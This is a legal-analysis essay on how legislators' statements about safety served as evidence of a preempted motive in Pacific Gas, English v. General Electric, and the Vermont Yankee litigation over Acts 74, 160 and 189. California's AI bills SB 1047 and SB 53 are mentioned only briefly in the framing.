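# Legislators' Statements as Evidence of Safety Motive: Entergy v. Shumlin and California's SB 1047 and SB 53

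## Federal control of nuclear safety and the Vermont Yankee dispute

*Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013) concerned Vermont Yankee, a nuclear power plant that the state legislature had given itself the power to close. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit struck down two Vermont laws, largely because recordings of hearings and debates showed legislators acting out of concern about radiation, which federal law bars states from regulating.

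Courts could in principle use legislators' statements as evidence of motive in the same way on other subjects. California's legislators and their allies spoke at length about safety when they wrote SB 1047, a bill on advanced artificial intelligence that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a later bill on the same subject that became law in 2025. Whether such statements can count against a state law depends on the federal law that is claimed to preempt it, which in Vermont's case was the Atomic Energy Act.

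### Preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Federal law can therefore displace state law, which is called preemption. Justice Harry Blackmun set out its three forms in the US Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Company* (1990).

In express preemption, Congress includes a clause in a federal statute stating which state laws it displaces, and courts interpret that clause. Conflict preemption requires no such clause and applies where nobody could obey both the state and federal rules, or where the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

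Field preemption occurs when Congress takes over a whole subject. Every state regulation of that subject is then invalid, even one that matches the federal rules in every detail. Courts may infer field preemption without an explicit statement from Congress, either from federal regulation so thorough that it leaves the states no room to add to it, or from a federal interest so dominant that it is assumed to exclude state law on the subject.

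Courts presume, however, that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". This presumption is weaker once a court has found that federal law occupies a field, because the dispute is then about the field's boundaries. A court may have to decide what a state law is really about, and one way to do so is to ask why the state passed it.

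### Who decides what about a nuclear plant

The Atomic Energy Act does not expressly bar states from refusing nuclear plants. The Supreme Court noted this in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the decisive precedent in the Vermont case, and then examined the Act's history to determine what Congress had implicitly reserved to the federal government.

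Until 1954 nuclear technology was a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974. The federal regulator had sole control over who could hold, use and transfer nuclear materials, but Congress gave it no authority over electricity generation itself or over whether a particular plant made economic sense to build. States had regulated electric utilities for decades, and the Supreme Court thought it "almost inconceivable" that Congress meant to leave those matters unregulated.

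Two savings clauses, which preserve stated kinds of state authority, support this reading. The first, enacted in 1954 and found at 42 U.S.C. 2018, says that nothing in the Act affects the authority of federal, state or local agencies over the "generation, sale, or transmission of electric power" from licensed nuclear facilities. When a congressman asked on the House floor whether the 1954 bill would require the Atomic Energy Commission to decide if the public needed a given plant, Representative Cole answered that existing federal and state authorities regulated that matter and said, "We do not touch that in any respect." In 1965 Congress added that the clause gave no agency power to restrict the commission's own activities. It wanted to undo an appeals court decision that had read the clause to let a municipality block power lines the commission needed.

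Congress added the second clause, 42 U.S.C. 2021(k), in 1959, as part of amendments that let states take over some regulation of nuclear materials by agreement with the federal regulator. It preserves state authority "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The Court noted that the clause, by its terms, limits only the section that contains it and gives the states no new power. But the clause classifies state rules by purpose, so two rules with the same practical effect could be treated differently.

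The result was a system of dual regulation. The federal government has complete control of radiological safety, meaning protection against radiation hazards. The states decide whether they need more generating capacity, what type of plant to license, how to use their land and what rates utilities may charge. When Minnesota tried to limit the radioactive waste that nuclear plants could discharge, it lost in court because it was regulating safety. A state that refuses to have any new nuclear plants is harder to classify. It is entitled to choose its sources of power, but it may be refusing because it thinks reactors are dangerous, and safety is a federal matter.

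### California's moratorium and the reason the Court accepted

*Pacific Gas* was that harder case. Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Utilities had expected to reprocess it, so they built pools at their plants only for short-term storage. Reprocessing did not become available, and by 1983 about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated nationwide. The Supreme Court saw a safety problem, because badly stored waste might leak and hurt people. It also saw an economic problem, because a reactor with no room for its spent fuel might have to shut down, and that risk makes it a poor investment even if nothing leaks.

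California's legislature responded in 1976 with a moratorium on certifying new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The legislature could nullify the finding. Two utilities sued in 1978, won in the trial court, lost on appeal, and lost again in the Supreme Court on 20 April 1983.

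All nine justices voted to uphold the moratorium, but Justice Byron White's opinion for seven of them rejected California's broad argument that a state may refuse all new plants until the federal government satisfies the state's safety concerns. White wrote that the federal government occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers that Congress had expressly given to the states, and that a state moratorium on construction "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field". He added two reasons that are closer to conflict preemption than to field preemption. Such a moratorium would contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could safely proceed while the disposal problem remained unsolved, and it would work against Congress's aim of making nuclear technology safe enough for widespread use.

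The moratorium therefore needed another rationale, which the Court found in a report by the California Assembly committee that had proposed the bill. The committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". It reasoned that without an approved means of disposal, waste would "clog" the fuel cycle and lead to unpredictable costs or to shutdowns. It also pointed out that its bills did not directly address the safety of disposal and required only that the federal government choose and accept a method. The appeals court had similarly said that California was concerned with whether a disposal method existed and left its adequacy to the federal government.

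The utilities had evidence that the moratorium was motivated by safety rather than economics. It had no cost test, so an approved disposal technology would lift it even if that technology was ruinously expensive. California had not stopped its utilities from building reactors in other states, as it might have done if its concern were economic, and it already had a public utilities commission to weigh the economics of each plant. Two related measures also suggested a safety motive. The legislature had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. Proposition 15 would also have barred new plants until there was a permanent means of waste disposal, and its stated reason was the threat of harm to "the land or the people" of California. A companion provision to the moratorium, which did become law, ordered a study of whether building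 reactors underground was necessary for "enhancing the public health and safety".

White answered each point. He wrote that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the federal government had settled on a method, so a moratorium that lasted until there was a method would also last until the cost could be estimated. He saw no sign that California utilities planned reactors elsewhere. A legislature, he reasoned, may decide for all plants at once a question that a commission could have decided plant by plant. Proposition 15 and the companion provision were not before the Court, and their origins did not "taint" the moratorium.

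That last answer is brief. If a legislature offers voters its bill as a substitute for a safety measure, and the two have much the same trigger, that is surely some evidence that people were worried about safety. It is not conclusive, because the moratorium, unlike Proposition 15, did not have California judge whether a disposal method was safe, which was the point at issue. Still, a court determined to find the legislature's real reasons would have looked into this evidence further.

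The Court declined to determine California's "true motive". White conceded that the signs of the state's intent were "subject to varying interpretation", but gave two reasons for not inquiring further. First, inquiry into legislative motive is "often an unsatisfactory venture", because legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons. Second, the inquiry would have been pointless here. States had kept enough authority over the need for power that a state opposed to nuclear plants could still block them by refusing individual certificates on economic grounds. If states abused that authority, Congress could take it back. The Court therefore accepted California's "avowed economic purpose".

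In *Pacific Gas*, the Court made a safety motive grounds for striking down a moratorium but also discouraged judges from looking for one. These two passages can be reconciled in more than one way. Perhaps a court should always accept the state's stated purpose, in which case a moratorium would fail only if the law itself gave safety as the reason. Or perhaps a court should accept the stated purpose when the evidence is mixed, as it was in California, and look harder when it is not. The Court did not choose between these readings, and did not have to, because the utilities' best evidence came from a failed ballot measure and a neighbouring provision. They had nothing comparable to recordings of the legislators who wrote the moratorium admitting that its purpose was safety.

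### Blackmun's objection, and his later opinion

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that the moratorium was valid but did not join the passage about safety motives. He thought the Court was wrong about states motivated by safety, and he noted that the passage was unnecessary to the result because the Court had found that safety was not California's motive.

Blackmun thought the federally occupied field was much narrower than "nuclear safety concerns" and covered only how to build and operate a plant so as to protect people from radiation. In his view, the threshold decision whether to have a plant belonged to the state, which could ban construction for any reason, including fear of a core meltdown. He also rejected the majority's other two grounds. A ban did not conflict with the NRC's judgment, he argued, because the NRC had only permitted construction and had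 not required it. Nor did a ban obstruct the purposes of Congress, which had wanted to make nuclear power available but had never required the states to "go nuclear".

Blackmun also worried that no public body would weigh nuclear power against the alternatives. The NRC evaluates the dangers of nuclear power but does not compare them with the risks and costs of coal, gas or other energy sources. If states could not make that comparison either, the decision would fall to the utility that wanted the plant.

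Blackmun's sharpest point, made in a footnote, is that if Congress did want as much nuclear power as possible, a moratorium would frustrate that aim equally whatever its framers' motives. This is hard to answer if the concern is obstruction. The majority's rule makes better sense as a rule about who gets to judge safety. Congress trusted a federal agency to decide whether reactors are safe enough, and a state that bans them as unsafe substitutes its own judgment for the agency's, while a state that bans them as too expensive does not. It is less clear that Congress wanted to prevent such judgments when they impose no safety standard on anyone. Blackmun found no evidence that it did, and thought it better to avoid "the elusive test of legislative motive".

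Seven years later, Justice Blackmun wrote for a unanimous Court in *English v. General Electric*. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear-fuels plant in North Carolina, had complained to the company and to the NRC that her co-workers were failing to clean up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left a contaminated work table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. She lost her job and sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The company argued, among other things, that her claim fell within the federally controlled field of nuclear safety.

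English and the federal government, which supported her, argued that under *Pacific Gas* any state law with a non-safety rationale falls outside the field. The Supreme Court disagreed. Blackmun explained that *Pacific Gas* had defined the field only in part "by reference to the motivation behind the state law". A state law with no safety motive still falls within the field if it has "some direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators of nuclear facilities make about radiological safety levels. A state minimum wage, for example, changes how a plant spends its money and might indirectly affect safety, but that effect is too remote to count. The state's law on emotional distress had nothing to do with radiation, and the prospect of paying damages to mistreated employees would influence safety decisions only indirectly. English's claim was therefore not preempted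 under either the motive test or the effects test, and her suit could go ahead.

*English* weakened the position of states that want to close a reactor. Blackmun had criticised the remark about motive as unnecessary in 1983, but his opinion in *English* treated it as part of the definition of the preempted field. However, the Court did not strike anything down because of motive, and it did not explain how a judge should determine the motive behind a contested law.

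### Legislators' words as evidence

The obvious place to look is the law's legislative history, which includes drafts, committee reports and analyses, hearings, floor debates, and statements by its backers. American judges have long disagreed about how much weight to give this material.

White's objection is that legislators vote for many different reasons, so a remark by one legislator is evidence only of that legislator's reasons. The record is also easy to manipulate, because a legislator who knows that judges will read the transcript can put in helpful reasons and leave out unhelpful ones. Some older California opinions were even warier of such evidence. A 1911 decision, quoted in *California Teachers Assn v. San Diego Community College District*, described legislative debates as "not appropriate sources of information" for discovering the meaning of a statute's language.

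A statute's text often does not settle what its makers intended, however, and some parts of the legislative record are better evidence than others. A committee report gives the views of the group that prepared the bill. The legislator who manages a bill on the floor is explaining it to colleagues who are about to vote, and the Second Circuit has counted such statements among the most authoritative kinds of legislative history. The Supreme Court itself relied heavily on legislative history in *Pacific Gas*, using floor statements from 1954 and 1965 to work out what Congress had left to the states and a committee report to identify California's purpose.

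Using the legislative record to interpret a law differs from using it to invalidate one. Representative Cole's answer on the House floor helped the Court decide what an unclear federal scheme covered. A judge who treats a state senator's remark as proof of a forbidden purpose may strike down a law whose text is clear and lawful, even though another legislature could pass the same text with a cleaner record and keep it. That result may seem strange, which is a reason to side with Blackmun. The argument against his position is that states should not be able to escape a federal prohibition by choosing their words.

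### The plant and the lawsuit

Vermont Yankee, a boiling water reactor in the town of Vernon, began operating in 1972 under a forty-year federal licence due to expire on 21 March 2012. Its first owner was a joint venture of eight New England utilities, in which two Vermont companies held 55 percent. The plant supplied about a third of the electricity that Vermont consumed.

In 1999 the owners began looking for a buyer. Entergy, a power company based in New Orleans, won the auction in 2001, but it also needed the Vermont Public Service Board to grant a certificate of public good, a state licence separate from the federal one. The Board had three members, and the Vermont Supreme Court could review its decisions. *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2012), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Vermont, describes the Board's review and the sale. The Board spent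 ten months on the application and considered closing the plant early instead of allowing the sale. Entergy, which said it knew of that possibility, promised Vermont's utilities about 55 percent of the plant's output until 2012 at favourable, capped prices. It also accepted that the Board had jurisdiction over whether the plant could run past March 2012, and waived any claim that federal law preempted that jurisdiction. The Board approved the sale in June 2002, with a certificate that would expire on the same day as the federal licence, and Entergy completed the purchase for $180 million on 31 July.

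After its sale to Entergy, the plant was a merchant generator, which meant it sold its power on the open wholesale market and had no captive local customers. In *Pacific Gas* the Court could assume that if a reactor became expensive to run, the state's residents would pay for it in their bills. That assumption no longer obviously held for Vermont after 2012.

Between 2005 and 2008 the legislature passed three laws about the plant, two of which moved decisions about its future from the Board to the legislature. In March 2011 the NRC renewed the plant's federal licence to 21 March 2032. The legislature had still not voted to let Vermont Yankee continue operating, and without its approval the plant would have to close in March 2012. Entergy sued the governor, Peter Shumlin, and other state officials on 18 April 2011. Judge J. Garvan Murtha held a trial from 12 to 14 September and ruled on 19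 January 2012. The Second Circuit decided the appeal on 14 August 2013.

Entergy's main claim was that the Atomic Energy Act preempted all three laws. The District Court agreed about all of the 2006 law and one provision of the 2005 law, and it barred the state from using either to shut the plant. The challenge to the 2008 law was moot because the inspection it required had already taken place. Two days before the state certificate expired, Judge Murtha extended the injunction to a second provision of the 2005 law that Vermont had begun to rely on. The Second Circuit affirmed all of these rulings.

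The other two claims were about the price of power. Entergy said Vermont was demanding a new contract at below-market prices as a condition of letting the plant run. It argued that any such demand was preempted by the Federal Power Act, which gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission exclusive control over wholesale electricity rates. Both courts held the claim premature because there was no new contract and Entergy had not asked the commission whether one would be lawful.

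Entergy's remaining argument rested on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, which limits how far a state may favour its own residents at the expense of other states. Entergy won on this argument at trial and lost on appeal. Judge Murtha had relied on testimony and filings by state officials, and on statements by legislators, to find that Vermont intended to insist on a low-priced power contract. He compared the case to one from 1982, in which New Hampshire had tried to stop a power company from exporting its electricity. The Second Circuit rejected the comparison. Vermont wanted low prices for its own utilities, but nothing in the record showed it trying to prevent utilities elsewhere from bargaining with Entergy too. The judges had no contract to examine, so they could not tell how one would affect other states, and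 they lifted that part of the injunction. They warned that a contract reserving a fixed share of the plant's output for Vermont would probably be unlawful.

Entergy thus won its first claim because of legislators' statements, but the statements were not enough for its third. Under *Pacific Gas*, a safety purpose could place a moratorium in the field reserved to the federal government as soon as it passed, but the Second Circuit held that a court could not yet judge an intention to drive a hard bargain.

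On 27 August 2013, thirteen days after its victory in the appeals court, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee for financial reasons. It blamed wholesale power prices pushed down by cheap natural gas, the high cost of running a single-reactor plant, and flaws in the design of the regional electricity market. The reactor shut down permanently on 29 December 2014.

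## Vermont's 2005 law on storing spent fuel

When Entergy bought Vermont Yankee, it wanted to raise the plant's output, build more storage for spent fuel and renew the federal licence. Jay Thayer, its vice president at the site, later testified that without any one of these "the business case falls apart". Entergy needed the legislature's permission to build the storage. Act 74 of 2005 granted that permission and also allowed the legislature to stop the plant in 2012.

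### Why Entergy needed permission

Judge Murtha traced the history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Decision and Order on the Merits of Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2012). In 2003 Entergy applied to raise the plant's output by 20 percent. It agreed to pay the state about $6 million of the extra revenue for environmental, low-income and economic programmes, and the Public Service Board approved the increase in March 2004. The higher output would produce more spent fuel, so the plant would run out of storage space in 2008, about eighteen months earlier than planned. The federal Department of Energy had contracted to take the waste away but was not doing so. Without more storage, the reactor would have had to stop four years before its licence expired.

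Entergy planned to use dry casks, sealed containers of steel and concrete that stand on an outdoor pad and hold fuel already cooled in a pool. The NRC had approved the system, but a 1977 state law barred anyone from building a storage facility for spent fuel unless the legislature first found that it promoted the "general good of the state". In 1979 the legislature exempted temporary storage by "Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation", which owned the plant at the time.

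Entergy assumed that the exemption went with the site. Peter Welch, the leader of the state senate, asked the attorney general whether this was true, and the attorney general's office replied on 30 April 2004 that the exemption belonged to the former owner. Entergy asked the legislature to change the word "Corporation" to "Station", but found no support.

### From Entergy's draft to the enacted text

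On 10 March 2005 Entergy sent legislators a draft law that would let it build the casks once the Board granted a certificate. The draft allowed twelve casks, unless the Board found that the plant needed a different number to run to the end of its existing licence and to unload the reactor core. The draft did not require Entergy to return to the legislature.

Committees of both houses held hearings through the spring, and a bill, H.545, followed on 23 May. Entergy would still need a certificate from the Board to operate after 21 March 2012, or to expand storage beyond what the bill authorised, but the legislature would have to approve first. The bill also imposed a charge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, with a minimum of $4 million a year, for as long as any of the plant's spent fuel stayed in Vermont. Entergy would owe the minimum even if the reactor was shut. A further charge applied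 to generating plants above 400 megawatts, and Entergy's was the only one in Vermont.

The bill's findings gave the reasons for these charges. The federal government had broken its contract to remove the fuel. Entergy would earn more than $35 million a year by selling the extra output at market prices that the Board did not regulate. Storing waste in Vermont was a "privilege", and "intergenerational equity" required the company to give something back to the state's future electricity consumers.

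Eight days later the House replaced the whole text on its committee's recommendation and passed the new version. It dropped both charges and the findings about the broken contract, Entergy's extra revenue and fairness to later generations. Thayer told employees in an email on 6 June that the charges were dropped because Entergy had objected to a fee with no end date, and legislative leaders had settled for fixed payments of about $2.5 million a year until 2012.

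The new findings were about energy supply. Vermont would have to replace a large part of its electricity whether or not the plant kept running. Its future supply should be "diverse, reliable, economically sound, and environmentally sustainable". Entergy's payments would go into a new clean energy fund to help pay for it. The Senate made minor changes, and the bill became law on 21 June.

Act 74 let Entergy build the storage with only a certificate from the Board. The Board first had to find that there was enough money to manage the fuel and that Entergy had committed to moving it to a federal site, had a plan to do so, and was complying with its agreements with the state. The certificate covered only fuel from the plant's operation up to 21 March 2012. Storing fuel from any later operation would "require the approval of the general assembly", Vermont's legislature.

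Entergy's challenge to the Act centred on this last requirement. A reactor cannot run without producing spent fuel, so the legislature could close the plant by not voting. Entergy could have appealed a refusal by the Board to the Vermont Supreme Court, but no court could review the legislature's failure to vote. Judge Murtha also noted that nothing else in Vermont's storage statute required legislative approval to put fuel into an existing facility. The pad that Entergy went on to build had room for 36 casks, enough to run the plant until 2032. Entergy would therefore have had nothing left to build, so the vote was not a check on new construction.

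Both sides later relied on this drafting history. The State of Vermont (2012), in its opening brief on appeal, called Entergy's draft the foundation of the Act and said that the draft limited storage to what the plant needed until 2012. Entergy's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees-Cross-Appellants* (2012) answered that legislators, not the company, had added the vote on what would happen afterwards. Both claims are correct. Entergy does not seem to have minded the vote much when the Act passed. The State of Vermont quoted the company as agreeing then that the "legislature needs to be involved in that future decision".

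### What legislators said

Vermont's legislature is a part-time body of 150 representatives and 30 senators, who have no personal staff. It produces no formal committee reports like the one the Supreme Court relied on in *Pacific Gas*, but it records its hearings. About 118 hours of recordings exist for Act 74, though the speakers are often unidentified. The House does not record its floor debates, so there is no recording of the debate in which it adopted the replacement text.

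In the committee hearings, more than a dozen witnesses spoke about the safety of spent fuel. An expert hired by the legislature's lawyers warned members that citizens had concerns "that you can't address directly the way they want them to be addressed". When a legislator said that dry casks were a safety issue, the expert advised against treating them "from the point of view of safety at all".

There is nothing improper about this advice. Legislators need to know what federal law forbids, and those who then drop the subject are obeying the law. The replies are more awkward for Vermont. One member of the House Natural Resources Committee criticized another for mentioning radiological safety, saying, "It can only be about economics and aesthetics."

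Another representative raised the "creative use of statute" and asked about a person who was concerned about safety but spoke of hiding the casks from view. A witness from the Department of Public Service, the state agency that represents the public in energy cases, replied that talking about aesthetics "in terms of berms", or earth banks, would be "totally acceptable". Entergy also quoted a representative's later objection that berms are ugly, at which people laughed. The witness was in effect explaining how to get a safety measure into law under another name, but the exchange concerned berms, not the 2012 vote.

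At a concluding committee meeting, a representative said that "the findings have been emasculated and sanitized" and noted that the bill no longer mentioned "high-level nuclear waste" or the fact that it stays dangerous for 100,000 years. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, the Second Circuit took the remark as praise for the committee's work. "Emasculated" is an odd word for praise, so the speaker may have been complaining. Either way, the remark hurts Vermont's case because it describes legislators removing references to danger from their stated reasons.

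The passages that Judge Murtha quoted from the 23 May version of the findings are mostly about money and a broken federal contract. When the House replaced them, it removed safety language and also economic reasons that Vermont could have used in court.

Senators were more open about safety. At a Finance Committee hearing on 2 June, one legislator heard that the legislature had no power to act on radiological safety, but kept saying that it wanted to. In the floor debate the next day, a senator said that the goal of the Natural Resources and Energy Committee had been "to review and provide the safest possible storage for spent fuel rods". Another recalled that public safety had been "of paramount concern" since January. The same senator had favoured anything that would "increase the role of our safety oversight", and told the chamber that "safety is the prime concern, safety is not for sale".

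Floor speeches are better evidence than stray remarks in committee, but these senators spoke mostly about storing fuel safely, and a senator can want safe casks without wanting to close the plant. A remark by another legislator comes closer to explaining the 2012 vote. That legislator trusted "the 180 people up here", the members of both houses, far more than the NRC to act as "an advocate for the population". That view is a reason to move the decision to the legislature, and it rests on a judgment about safety regulation that federal law does not let states make.

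The State of Vermont replied that the recorded safety comments on Act 74 came from only a few legislators. The House had approved the bill 113 to 5, and most who voted for it left no recorded reason.

### The memorandum of understanding

On the day the Act became law, Entergy signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Public Service. Entergy agreed to keep the storage pad at least 100 feet from the floodplain and to space the casks so that workers could reach each one. It would monitor the casks' temperature, take radiation readings by hand every month and report the results to the Department. It would surround the hottest fuel in the cooling pool with cooler fuel. It would also study, in more detail than the NRC required, whether a nearby riverbank might collapse, although it considered the danger "not credible".

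In the memorandum, Entergy also agreed to pay $15,625,000 into the clean energy fund and waived any claim that federal law preempted its obligations under the agreement.

Several people said openly why these terms were not in the bill. The legislature's counsel told the Senate Natural Resources Committee that an earlier draft had contained a "laundry list" of issues about casks, which the memorandum now covered. A Department witness explained that the federal government had jurisdiction over radiological safety, so anything related to it was "better to have in an agreed upon MOU than to have in the bill". A senator also thought it was a benefit that the memorandum dealt with "some health and safety issues" on which federal law barred the state from legislating. Thayer testified at trial that the legislature itself had supplied some of the technical requirements, which overlapped with NRC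 rules.

A judge who relies on a legislator's speech has to decide whether the people who voted shared the speaker's reasons. The memorandum's safety terms can be understood without that judgment, since monthly radiation readings are plainly about radiation. The Act itself tied these terms to the storage permit by barring the Board from approving the casks unless Entergy was complying with its memoranda. The Second Circuit therefore considered the memorandum before the recordings of what legislators had said. It reasoned from the safety terms that the Act's main aim was neither to diversify the power supply nor to lower costs.

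However, the waiver taken alone may show only that the state's lawyers were careful. Entergy signed the agreement, and companies often waive claims when they settle with a regulator. Entergy had given Vermont a similar waiver when it bought the plant in 2002. The distance between two casks is also unrelated to who should decide the plant's future in 2012.

The innocent explanation is harder to accept because officials testified that they were using a contract out of concern that a statute with the same terms might not survive. The waiver did not save the Act. Judge Murtha rejected Vermont's argument at trial that Entergy's earlier conduct should bar its claim, and Entergy pointed out that the state did not challenge this ruling in its opening brief on appeal.

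A concurring judge in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2013) thought that Vermont's laws mostly changed who made the decision and did not themselves impose safety requirements on the plant. But in the judge's view, Act 74 was "clearly preempted" to the extent that it incorporated the memorandum's requirements for the casks. On this view, those requirements are themselves safety regulation and would be invalid regardless of what legislators said.

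The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had said something similar about the riverbank study in 2012, in Entergy's suit for damages over the federal government's failure to collect the fuel. Entergy quoted that court's conclusion that the study was "directly motivated by safety concerns" and "likely preempted".

### The other reasons Vermont gave

Some legislators gave reasons that had nothing to do with radiation, and Vermont cited them in court. Senator Lyons wanted the state to build its own "diverse and sustainable power sources". Representative Dostis said that the clean energy money would help "bridge that gap" when Entergy no longer supplied Vermont with electricity. Others talked about how the casks would look, the federal government's failure to build a repository, and the need for storage to prevent an early closure. Some also said that renewing the licence would be a mistake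 because the plant's reasonable life ended in 2012, or worried that Entergy would shut the plant down and walk away.

None of the passages Vermont cited convinced Judge Murtha that the legislature would have required the 2012 vote if it had not also wanted to regulate radiological safety. He read the Act's findings on renewable energy as part of the section that created the clean energy fund, which Entergy no longer challenged. Some of the cited passages also concerned payments into the fund. He found that radiological safety was "the primary motivating force" behind the Act, and behind the vote requirement in particular.

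His point about the fund is a good one. A law that sets up a renewable energy fund will naturally include findings about renewable energy, and those findings do not explain why the legislature should vote on spent fuel. Several of the other passages explain why the plant should get its casks, but not why it might have to close later. The fear that Entergy would walk away, however, bears directly on whether the plant should run past 2012, and it is at least partly a worry about who would pay for the clean-up. The judge listed this fear but did not say why it was not enough.

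Vermont also argued that if legislators had wanted to close the plant because it was unsafe, they could have refused to pass anything, and the plant would have run out of storage in 2008. Instead, they let Entergy build the casks and keep the plant running. Entergy answered that a refusal could also have been challenged as preempted, and that the only issue was why legislators had required the later vote.

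Vermont's argument makes it less likely that most legislators thought the plant too dangerous to run at all, but it is weaker against what the judge found. Vermont's utilities had a contract to buy the plant's electricity cheaply until 2012, and when the Board approved the casks in April 2006, it estimated the saving from 2008 onwards at about $61 million. A legislature could accept the risk while that contract lasted and still want the authority to close the plant on safety grounds once it ended.

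## Vermont's 2006 and 2008 laws on keeping the plant open

Act 74 gave Vermont's legislature a vote on the spent fuel that Vermont Yankee would produce after March 2012, but it left the plant's operating certificate to the Public Service Board. Act 160 of 2006 gave the legislature a vote on the certificate too. Act 189 of 2008 ordered an inspection of the plant to inform that vote.

### How Act 160 worked

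Under Act 160, no nuclear plant in Vermont could run past the date in its certificate of public good unless the legislature approved and found that operation would "promote the general welfare". After that approval, the plant still needed a new certificate from the Board. Vermont Yankee was the only nuclear plant in the state.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, the owner had to petition the Board at least four years before the approval would take effect. The Department of Public Service would arrange studies at the owner's expense, and there would be three public meetings. The legislature could hold any further proceedings it thought appropriate. If it passed a law approving the plant, the Board would decide on the certificate, using current estimates of costs and benefits instead of those used for the 2002 certificate. From July 2008, the Board could start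 work before the legislature voted, but it could not issue a final order before then.

The studies had to cover the need for the plant, cheaper alternatives, evacuation plans, and who would pay for closing the plant and looking after its waste. They also had to cover "long-term environmental, economic, and public health issues", including those about dry casks. Judge Murtha read this as a call to study the effects of nuclear waste on public health, which is a federal matter.

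Vermont's lawyers disagreed. In *Brief of Appellants*, the state's opening brief on appeal, Sorrell, Kline and colleagues (2012) argued that public health covers much more than radiation. That is true in general, and Vermont's ordinary law on new gas and electric facilities already required the Board to consider "public health and safety". But it is hard to think of a public health issue with casks of spent fuel that doesn't involve radiation.

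Before Act 160, an owner applied to the Board to renew a certificate. The Board held hearings and had to make findings of fact, which the owner could challenge on appeal. State law also generally kept a licence in force until the agency ruled on a renewal application, so the owner could keep operating during a delay.

Act 160 reversed the effect of delay. If the legislature did nothing, the certificate would expire and the plant would have to close, without any legislator having to vote against it or give a reason. As with Act 74's vote on spent fuel, Entergy would have nothing to appeal, even if legislators had not acted because they feared a radiation leak.

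Legislators knew this when they passed the Act. On 19 April 2006 Rich Smith, the Department's deputy commissioner, told the House Natural Resources Committee that if the legislature did not act, it would in effect be refusing. He suggested a clause that would treat silence as approval after a certain time. The next day two utilities that bought power from the plant asked for a fixed decision date so they could plan their supplies. The enacted law contained no such clause and set no deadline for the legislature. Legislators serve two-year terms and cannot bind their successors, so Entergy might not have known until the last day whether the plant could keep operating.

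Sorrell and colleagues replied that the arrangement was not unusual. Since 1977 Vermont had required the legislature's approval before anyone could build a new nuclear plant, and Act 160 extended the rule to plants whose certificates were expiring. This is a fair point about the form of the law, but for Entergy, needing permission to keep running a plant it had already bought was very different from needing permission to build one.

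The filing rule is still in Vermont's code, in the General Assembly's *Construction or extended operation of nuclear plant; public engagement process*, although the courts barred the state from enforcing it against the plant.

### The failed vote of 2010

Entergy petitioned for a new certificate in March 2008. The Board held hearings in 2009 but could not rule until the legislature had voted. In January 2010 Entergy disclosed that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was leaking at the plant. According to Sorrell and colleagues, the leak came from underground pipes that the company had told the Board under oath it did not have. *A new wildcard thrown into the legislative process*, a report in the local newspaper The Commons, described the Board reopening earlier testimony because of the error. Governor Jim Douglas, the plant's most prominent supporter in the state, said he had lost confidence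 in it.

On 17 February 2010 the legislature's lawyers presented S.289 to the Senate Finance Committee. The three-page bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to approval for continued operation of the Vermont Yankee* (2010), contained what Act 160 required. It declared that another twenty years of operation would promote the general welfare, and it approved operation and fuel storage until 21 March 2032, provided the Board agreed. It also found that utilities would benefit from advance notice if the plant was going to close.

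A week later, on 24 February, the Senate voted 26 to 4 against advancing the bill to a third reading. One of the four senators who voted for the bill called the proceedings "a blatant political power play". Several reports were still pending. In March a study by consultants, utilities and state economists estimated that closing the plant would mean about 1,100 fewer jobs a year and more than $60 million less in annual personal income.

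The majority gave many reasons. Senator Racine wanted an energy policy built on efficiency and renewable power. Entergy was proposing to move Vermont Yankee and several other old reactors into a separate company, Enexus. Senator Brock, who had supported the plant, objected that Enexus would be "debt-ridden", and Senator Cummings asked who would pay to dismantle the reactors if Enexus went bankrupt. Peter Shumlin, then a senator, said that Entergy was asking too much for its power, and cited the tritium leak as proof that "reliability is a problem". In committee, another senator had spoken of Vermonters who did not want to sleep with "one eye open".

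A majority in one chamber was enough to stop the bill. The vote produced no findings that a court could use to tell whether the refusal was based on economic concerns or on concerns about radiation.

The vote is much weaker evidence of why the legislature passed Act 160. The leak and the Enexus plan came after the act, and Judge Murtha held that the events of 2010 were irrelevant to what legislators intended when they passed the three laws.

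A March 2011 bill to remove the requirement of legislative approval died in committee (LegiScan, *An Act Relating To Removing The Requirement Of Legislative Approval*, 2011). The NRC renewed the plant's federal licence the same month. Shumlin, by then governor, responded that the plant still needed state approval and, Seven Days reported, cited the tritium leaks among the reasons to close it.

### The drafts and votes of 2006

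Entergy applied to the NRC for its renewal in the last week of January 2006. On 1 February, the Senate Finance Committee held its first hearing on S.124, the bill that became Act 160. The draft before the committee would have barred an owner from applying for a federal renewal without a certificate from the Board. A Department witness warned that federal law would probably preempt this rule, and the enacted law does not contain it.

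The timing suggests that Entergy's application prompted the hearing, but it does not show a motive. When an owner asks to run a plant for twenty more years, a legislature has as much reason to think about power supplies as about radiation. The abandoned rule hurts Vermont's case more, because it would have let the state block the federal safety review before it began.

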